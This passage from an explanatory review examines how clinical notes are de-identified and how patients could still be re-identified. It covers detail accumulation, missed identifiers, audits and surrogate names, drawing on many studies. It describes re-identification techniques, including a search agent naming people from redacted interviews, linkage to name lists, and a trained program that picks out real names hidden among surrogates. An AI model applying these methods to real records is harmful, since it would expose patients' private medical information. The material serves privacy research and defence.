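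Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify scientists in partially redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published. A search agent named 9 of 33 correctly, as far as the team could judge, and 2 incorrectly. The agent cost $1 to $4 per person on the team's other profiles. The scientists had described research that they had also published under their own names. A patient's notes could similarly describe an accident that the local paper had reported with the patient's name.

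### Details that accumulate

MIMIC-III has about 45 notes per patient, and users can see which notes belong to the same patient. A detail that is harmless in one note may therefore help identify the patient when combined with details from the others.

Weatherhead and colleagues simulated this accumulation for doctors who consult a chatbot about a patient over several messages. They took 5,000 synthetic patients, revealed up to 11 details about each, one at a time, and counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patients still matched. The details, none of which was on the Safe Harbor list, began with age by decade, sex, race, ethnicity and marital status, and continued with diagnoses, the main medication and the year of the first visit. The simulation used no real conversations and no language model.

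The age decade alone reduced the typical group to about 13,700 people. After all the details were added, 79.9 percent of patients were in a group smaller than five, usually after seven details, and 64.6 percent were the only person who matched. When the rarest details were added first, four were typically enough.

A single discharge summary can contain most of these details, so the finding plausibly extends from chats to notes. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because the simulator generates many attributes independently, while in real patients they cluster. Real groups could therefore be larger or smaller. The simulator also records ancestry in unusually fine detail, and ethnicity caused one of the steepest drops. The attacker would still need a list of names with the same details.

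Ford and colleagues describe a Scottish project that examined a year of real discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. A divorce or the ages of a patient's children would not identify anyone on their own, but having several records about the same patient increased the risk of identification.

### Measuring the risk of a single note

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each note a list of people it might describe, built so that the right person is on the list with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A short list means that the note is risky, so a hospital could use the lists to decide which notes to hold back, which it could not do from an average success rate.

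The hospital runs an attack on notes whose patients it knows. For each note, the attack assigns a probability to every candidate. A candidate's score is the total probability of that candidate and everyone else ranked at least as high. With 99 test notes and a 90 percent target, the hospital sorts the 99 scores of the true patients and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff. For a new note, the hospital lists every candidate whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the top four candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, their scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.8 would leave two names.

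A hospital could then refuse to release notes with fewer than, for example, 11 names on the list. Huang and colleagues caution that the length of the list does not give the probability of re-identification, since one of the 11 may be much more likely than the rest. The 90 percent guarantee applies on average across notes like those in the test and only to the attack that the hospital ran, so the hospital would need to run a new test for a newer model or a better database. If 30 percent of patients are missing from the database, lists drawn from it can include the right person at most 70 percent of the time.

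### The case for secure research environments

Ford and colleagues argue that such attacks are weak evidence of the risk to notes kept in a secure data environment, where researchers work inside a system controlled by the data's custodian. They compare it to a reference library, where books cannot be borrowed. British environments follow the "Five Safes" principles, which cover data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Researchers need training, an approved project and an employer that signs an agreement. They cannot bring in other data without permission, and staff check results before releasing them.

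These controls block the table-matching attacks directly, because an attacker who cannot import a list of names has nothing to match the notes against. Ford and colleagues know of no published method for re-identifying patients under such conditions. They put the remaining risk close to zero, using a product of three probabilities for notes whose names have been replaced with surrogates:

```
risk = P(the software misses an identifier)
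       × P(the attacker recognises it as real)
       × P(the attacker gains access)
```

They put the first at about 1 to 3 percent, based on the best software's recall, and the other two near zero.

This calculation covers only missed identifiers, so it leaves out cases such as a researcher from Mrs. Thornbury's church recognising her from the organ playing. Ford and colleagues discuss this kind of recognition separately, using the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They argue that it would expose only one person at a time. Such a researcher would already have access and would need no list of names, so protection would come mainly from vetting and penalties for misuse.

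Language models complicate the ban on outside data because a model installed inside the environment contains whatever it learned in training, which may include news stories and obituaries. Wen and Li found that, without searching the web, some models can name people who have public web pages. Most patients are less visible online, but a custodian that bans newspaper archives would have reason to ask what an approved model was trained on.

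Maier and colleagues also judge the risk to be low, but they attribute this to better masking. In a summary of their work, Maier writes that pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe" when enough detection programs are combined. Their ten-name test supports this claim with respect to restoring names. They gave the model no obituaries or patient tables to compare with the letters, so they did not test linkage through the details left after masking.

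Jiang and colleagues disagree with Ford and colleagues about how much de-identification achieves, but they too want stricter access for riskier data, along with regular audits and watermarks to help trace leaked copies. MIMIC-III offers less control than a secure environment because approved users download the notes to their own computers, where only the agreement they signed stops them from comparing a note with a newspaper archive.

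## Audits of the identifiers that de-identification misses

An attacker who finds a real name that the masking software missed, such as "Ruth" in Mrs. Thornbury's note, does not need to restore a mask or search a newspaper archive. Hospitals look for missed names by auditing a sample of notes before they share the rest.

### How an audit finds missed identifiers

In a typical audit, people mark every identifier in a sample of notes, and auditors count how many of them the software removed. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) cites an earlier measurement of about 87 seconds per note for marking by hand. At that speed, one person working full time would need about 25 years to mark all of MIMIC-III.

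People also overlook identifiers. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians mark the identifiers in each of 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from a UK hospital group. Each clinician missed 1 to 3 percent of the identifying words that the other found, and all their disagreements came from such oversights.

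If two readers overlook identifying words at random, both will miss the same word less than once in 2,000 times. A second reader helps much less if neither reader thinks of a local abbreviation as an identifier, because both will leave it unmarked every time.

An answer key can also contain the software's mistakes. In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025) had one of their models mark the test documents, then corrected its marks by hand. This saves work, but a reviewer may be more likely to miss a name that the model left unmarked.

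Berzi and colleagues also checked the masked text and found that 147 of 12,472 identifiers (1.18 percent) remained. Running the software again on that text reduced the number to 41 (0.33 percent), most of them fragments such as a first name standing alone. The team attributed many of the first-round misses to spelling and grammatical mistakes in the records.

### Identifiers that people and software both missed

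A language model can check notes in addition to human annotators, and in one audit it found identifiers that the annotators had missed. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, used 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The team asked eight language models to replace the identifiers in each note with placeholders, using three versions of the prompt.

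The first prompt listed HIPAA's 18 categories. The second also named four kinds of local identifier: staff names next to credentials, pager numbers, the hospital's names and abbreviations, and the names of its buildings. The third added examples of text to leave alone, such as drug doses and clock times.

The models masked 414 strings that the annotators had not marked, which would normally count as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them in context and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. They covered 22 different terms, including "TCH" for the hospital, "Mark Wallace Tower" and codes for operating rooms. The team then marked these terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most. This added 227 identifiers (209 places, nine names and nine others) to the original 1,531.

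The table shows how the correction changed the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best overall score.

| Prompt | Recall, original key, 100 notes | Precision, original key, 100 notes | Recall, corrected key, 10 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA categories | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Plus local identifiers | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| Plus examples of what to keep | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

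The first prompt found 97.2 percent of the identifiers in those ten notes when scored against the original key, but only 84.7 percent after more identifiers were added to the key, so it missed nearly all the added ones. An auditor using only the original key would have rated the first prompt almost as safe as the others.

The 98 percent figures are less reliable. Palacios and colleagues picked the ten notes because the models disagreed with the annotators on them, and the terms added to the key came from the models' output. The team also wrote the second and third prompts after studying the first prompt's errors on the same 100 notes. The key still lacks any identifiers that both the models and the people missed, and the expert did not review the other 365 strings.

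Most of the added identifiers would also reveal little by themselves. A reader who knows a collection comes from Texas Children's Hospital learns nothing from "TCH". Palacios and colleagues count such terms as protected because a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child. A building name or clinic code could help identify a child this way, but the nine personal names are the more obvious danger.

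None of the 14 arrangements in which models checked each other's work or voted had a better overall score than one request with the third prompt. The four best models had about a fifth of their missed identifiers in common, mainly partial dates and local terms.

### Audits at other hospitals

Kuo and colleagues tested nine systems on their UK reports, and the table gives results for seven. The prompts for the language models included five or ten worked examples.

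| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 90.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 90.5% | 2.1% |

Llama 3 8B had the best recall because it deleted so much. About 12 of every 13 words it removed were not identifiers, and some of those were diagnoses or symptoms. Gemma 7B invented text, including an old injury and an upcoming appointment. These are older models, and several 2026 models in the Texas study had high recall and far better precision.

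Local training can also improve detection of one type of identifier while worsening detection of another. AnonCAT at first found only 24 percent of phone numbers, because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions. After fine-tuning it found 99 percent, but its recall for names fell from 98 to 79 percent. GPT-4 did much better on pathology reports, which follow a template, than on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays.

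*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned in Bordeaux on nurses' notes from an emergency department and tested on 3,000 other notes. The model left identifiers in 63 of them. Most of these identifiers were places, usually the names of health or social services. Four notes still contained a person's name, three of them doctors' names and one a patient's.

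Only 935 of the 3,000 notes contained any identifier, so four missed names is a higher failure rate than four in 3,000 suggests. Those notes contained 555 names, of which about 0.7 percent were missed. In 29 of the 63 failures, the model had classified the whole note as free of identifiers.

The Bordeaux models also found identifiers that human annotators had missed. Dorémus checked notes that the models had flagged but the annotators had classed as free of identifiers, and nine of them did contain one. Two experts had independently overlooked these five places, three names and a date. Most of the models' other flags in these notes were false alarms, so a person still had to check them.

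### Whose identifiers the software misses

Zambare and colleagues tested whether software trained on American identifiers also finds those of people with other backgrounds. They filled the placeholders in MIMIC-III discharge summaries with American surrogates and trained several models on the result. They then replaced the identifiers in the test notes with names, addresses, phone numbers and other details generated for Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali speakers, leaving the notes in English.

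BERT found 99 percent of the American identifiers but only 75 to 83 percent of the others. The share it missed was about 25 times as large in the Bengali set as in the American set. Llama 3.3 70B, which the team prompted rather than trained, still found 95 to 97 percent, but it also masked many ordinary words. These figures cover all types of identifier, so they don't show how often the models missed names. In a separate test of names alone, most models found men's and women's names about equally well, with differences generally below five percentage points.

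More varied training data largely solved the problem. After training on all the language groups, three BERT models found more than 99 percent of the identifiers in each of the five sets. Models trained without the group being tested still found at least 97.5 percent in all but one case, where the figure was 95.1 percent. The surrogates came from a software library with fairly short name lists for some languages, so real names may be harder to find.

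Maier and colleagues found a similar gap in news and other general texts in English, Chinese and Arabic. Their combination of 13 detection programs found 99 percent of people's names in English, 93 percent in Chinese and 88 percent in Arabic, but only 61 percent of all identifiers in Arabic.

### From a recall figure to a number of patients

The number of identifiers a release would expose depends on how many the original notes contain as well as on the software's recall. If a collection contains a million identifiers and the software finds 99 percent of them, 10,000 remain. Ford and colleagues estimate that even the best software misses 1 to 3 percent, so 99 percent is an optimistic assumption.

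The misses spread over many notes. MIMIC-III has about six masks per note and 45 notes per patient. If a program with 99 percent recall missed identifiers at random, then

```
notes with at least one left:    1 − 0.99^6   ≈ 0.06
patients with at least one left: 1 − 0.99^270 ≈ 0.93
```

Missed identifiers cluster in practice, so they would affect fewer notes and patients than if they were spread evenly. Still, a de-identification program can have excellent recall and leave at least one identifier in most patients' records.

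Far fewer of the leftovers would be patients' names. Kuo and colleagues counted 17,496 identifying words, of which 6,901 were parts of names, but only 31 of those belonged to patients. The rest were the names of healthcare staff. With the same proportions in a collection of a million identifying words,

```
patients' names in the collection: 1,000,000 × 31 / 17,496 ≈ 1,770
patients' names missed:            1,770 × 0.01 ≈ 18
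```

These 18 are single words, so they could make up at most nine full names. The calculation assumes that the software misses patients' names as often as other identifiers.

Other kinds of notes may name patients more often than radiology and pathology reports do. In Bordeaux, the software missed one patient's name among about 1,900 identifiers, or roughly 500 per million. With only one case, the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. The count excludes the names of relatives such as Ruth, which Safe Harbor also protects.

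### Looking for missed identifiers in MIMIC-III

Researchers who test masking software on MIMIC-III usually treat the surrogates they inserted as the complete list of identifiers. Any real name that the original program missed is not on that list, so a new tool that finds it gets a lower score.

Aghakasiri and colleagues tested a version of ClinicalBERT on 2,000 discharge summaries, and it flagged 16,532 tokens that were not surrogates. Most were probably ordinary words, but an auditor of MIMIC-III could start with such a list, just as the Texas team found gaps in its answer key through the models' apparent errors.

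In testing, the original program missed 27 identifiers per 100,000 words. At that rate, the nearly 500 million tokens of MIMIC-III would contain about 135,000 missed identifiers. This estimate is rough because the test covered only nursing notes and the MIMIC team later extended the program.

The MIMIC agreement requires users to report any identifying information they find. The maintainers can then remove it from later releases, but it remains in copies that users have already downloaded.

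Auditing a collection as large as MIMIC-III with a large language model would be slow. In Zambare and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B processed about 10 words a second on two graphics processors, while ClinicalBERT processed about 2,400 on one. At those speeds, processing MIMIC-III once would take more than a year and a half with Llama and less than three days with ClinicalBERT. A hospital could therefore use a small model to mask identifiers in all its notes and a large one to check a sample.

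### Hiding real names among false ones

Replacing detected identifiers with realistic surrogates gives some protection to the identifiers that the software misses. If the software replaces names with bracketed placeholders, a leftover "Ruth" is obviously real. If it instead changes Alice Thornbury to Joan Mercer and Dr. Feldman to Dr. Ellis, a reader can't easily tell that Ruth is the only real name. Stanford's medical school uses surrogates for this reason, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*.

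Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2012), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested the idea on 81 notes. They had software replace the identifiers it found with surrogates and asked three readers to pick out the real ones that remained. About 90 percent went undetected. Carrell and colleagues calculated that a program with 94 percent recall could then protect more than 99 percent of identifiers, because readers would recognise only a tenth of the remaining 6 percent:

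```
0.94 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.994
```

Later attackers did better, with four readers finding an average of 27 percent of the leftover identifiers in 200 documents from two healthcare organisations. Readers who worked at the organisation found 32 percent, and outsiders found 22 percent. The average for patients' names was 23 percent. Nearly two thirds of the strings the readers picked out were actually surrogates.

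A machine-assisted attack correctly picked out 211 of 310 leftover identifiers (68 percent), but also mistook 191 surrogates for real identifiers. The attacker took 800 notes in which surrogates had replaced the identifiers caught by the hospital's software, marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of them, and trained a program on those marks. Most of the marked strings were surrogates, so the program learned to recognise the kinds of identifier that the hospital's software had caught. The attacker then ran it on the other half. If the program failed to flag something that a person would recognise as an identifier, the hospital's software had probably missed it too, so the string was likely to be real.

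For the collection with 10,000 missed identifiers, these results would mean the following.

| Attacker | Recognised as real | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers, first test | about 1,000 | about 9,000 |
| Four readers, later test | 2,700 | 7,300 |
| Attacker with a trained program | 6,800 | 3,200 |

None of these attackers used a current language model, which might detect subtler signs, such as a surname that fits the patient's birthplace better than the names around it.

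*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* points out a further weakness of consistent surrogates. If "Joan Mercer" appears twenty times in a patient's record and "Thornbury" once, a reader may guess that "Thornbury" is the real name. A correct guess would identify the patient in every note in the record. A hospital could vary the surrogates so that a missed real name would not stand out, but researchers would lose the consistency they need.

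Surrogates may also protect some patients less than others. The system the Stanford team described matched surrogate names to gender but not to ethnicity. If most of the false names in a note are English, a leftover Bengali name will be easier to spot. Zambare and colleagues' results suggest that software trained on American data is also more likely to miss such a name.

Hospitals should look for missed identifiers before they insert surrogates, because a second program run on text with placeholders flags mainly what the first one missed. Once surrogates are in the text, the second program also flags the false names, unless the hospital excludes them using its own list of replacements.

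### Detection, linkage and usefulness in one study

Maier and colleagues, most of them at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, measured missed identifiers and loss of usefulness, and tested attacks, on the same documents. They used the German cardiology letters, court rulings and general texts, as well as 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. They masked every string that at least one of their 13 detection programs flagged.

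In the German letters, de-identification missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, which affected one of 400 letters and one of 270 patients. This is an impressive result, but the names were artificial, and real ones include misspellings and nicknames. When the team counted other types of identifier, 9.5 percent of the letters still contained at least one. That figure excludes dates, which the team deliberately kept, so the letters would not meet Safe Harbor.

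The team then attacked the masked texts. One attack compared how often each surrogate appeared with how common real names are, since the most frequent surrogate might stand for the most common name. It recovered no names. The only correct names were ones that the detection programs had missed.

Another attack used the words that usually appear around people's names to guess who they were. The results were clearest for the emails, because the same people appear in many messages. The table shows how often the attack ranked the right person first among 3,697 candidates.

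| How the team masked the emails | Names found by the software | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | – | 71.98% |
| All 13 programs had to agree | 4.4% | 25.51% |
| At least two had to agree | 83.1% | 5.09% |
| One was enough | 99.1% | 0.93% |

Requiring two programs to agree raised the number of names left in the emails from 152 to 1,816. With the strictest masking, an attacker who could train on examples still ranked the right person first 3.94 percent of the time, about 146 times the chance rate. The attack failed on the masked German letters, but it had succeeded only 2.73 percent of the time on the unmasked ones. More than half of the patients appeared in only one document each, so there was little to compare.

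Maier and colleagues conclude that hospitals should focus on finding more identifiers instead of designing cleverer replacements. The email results support this, since every loss in recall made people easier to recognise. But no detection program finds every identifier, and surrogates can make the names it misses harder to notice.

### Medical details lost to masking

In the emails, masking everything that any program flagged also replaced 38 percent of the words that were not identifiers. To measure the harm in the German letters, Maier and colleagues used software to extract medications from them. The software scored 0.371 on the original text, 0.364 when the team masked only what a majority of the programs had flagged, and 0.346 when they masked everything that any program had flagged. Only the second drop was statistically significant. The software performed poorly even on the original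 text, so the score of better software might drop by more or less.

Software that labels the sections of a letter lost more accuracy with surrogates than with placeholders. Software that looks for names did much worse with placeholders, mainly because it did not recognise a tag such as [PERSON] as a name. The better replacement therefore depends on how researchers want to use the notes.

The amount of lost text also varies with the kind of note. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested several tools on MIMIC-III and on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta.

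| Tool | MIMIC-III: identifiers missed | MIMIC-III: other words masked | Letters: identifiers missed | Letters: other words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 5.0% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Presidio, from Microsoft | 19.9% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 18.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the answer keys. The key for the letters did not include the names of doctors and clinics, so each one that a tool masked counted as an error. Llama also had an advantage on the letters because the team had developed its prompt using a tenth of them.

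These percentages count all words equally, although deleting a drug name might do harm that deleting "the" does not. Zambare and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each sentence kept its medical information after masking. Most tools scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1, and Presidio scored 0.89.

Bao (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, found that replacing identifiers with surrogates or plain redactions changed the accuracy of software that assigns diagnosis codes by at most one percentage point. Aghakasiri and colleagues warn that diagnosis codes are a narrow test, because they usually stay the same when a note loses details about family or work. Deleting Mrs. Thornbury's piano teaching and organ playing would not change her codes, but researchers studying how older people recover from falls would lose useful information. Those details are also the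 ones most likely to identify her.
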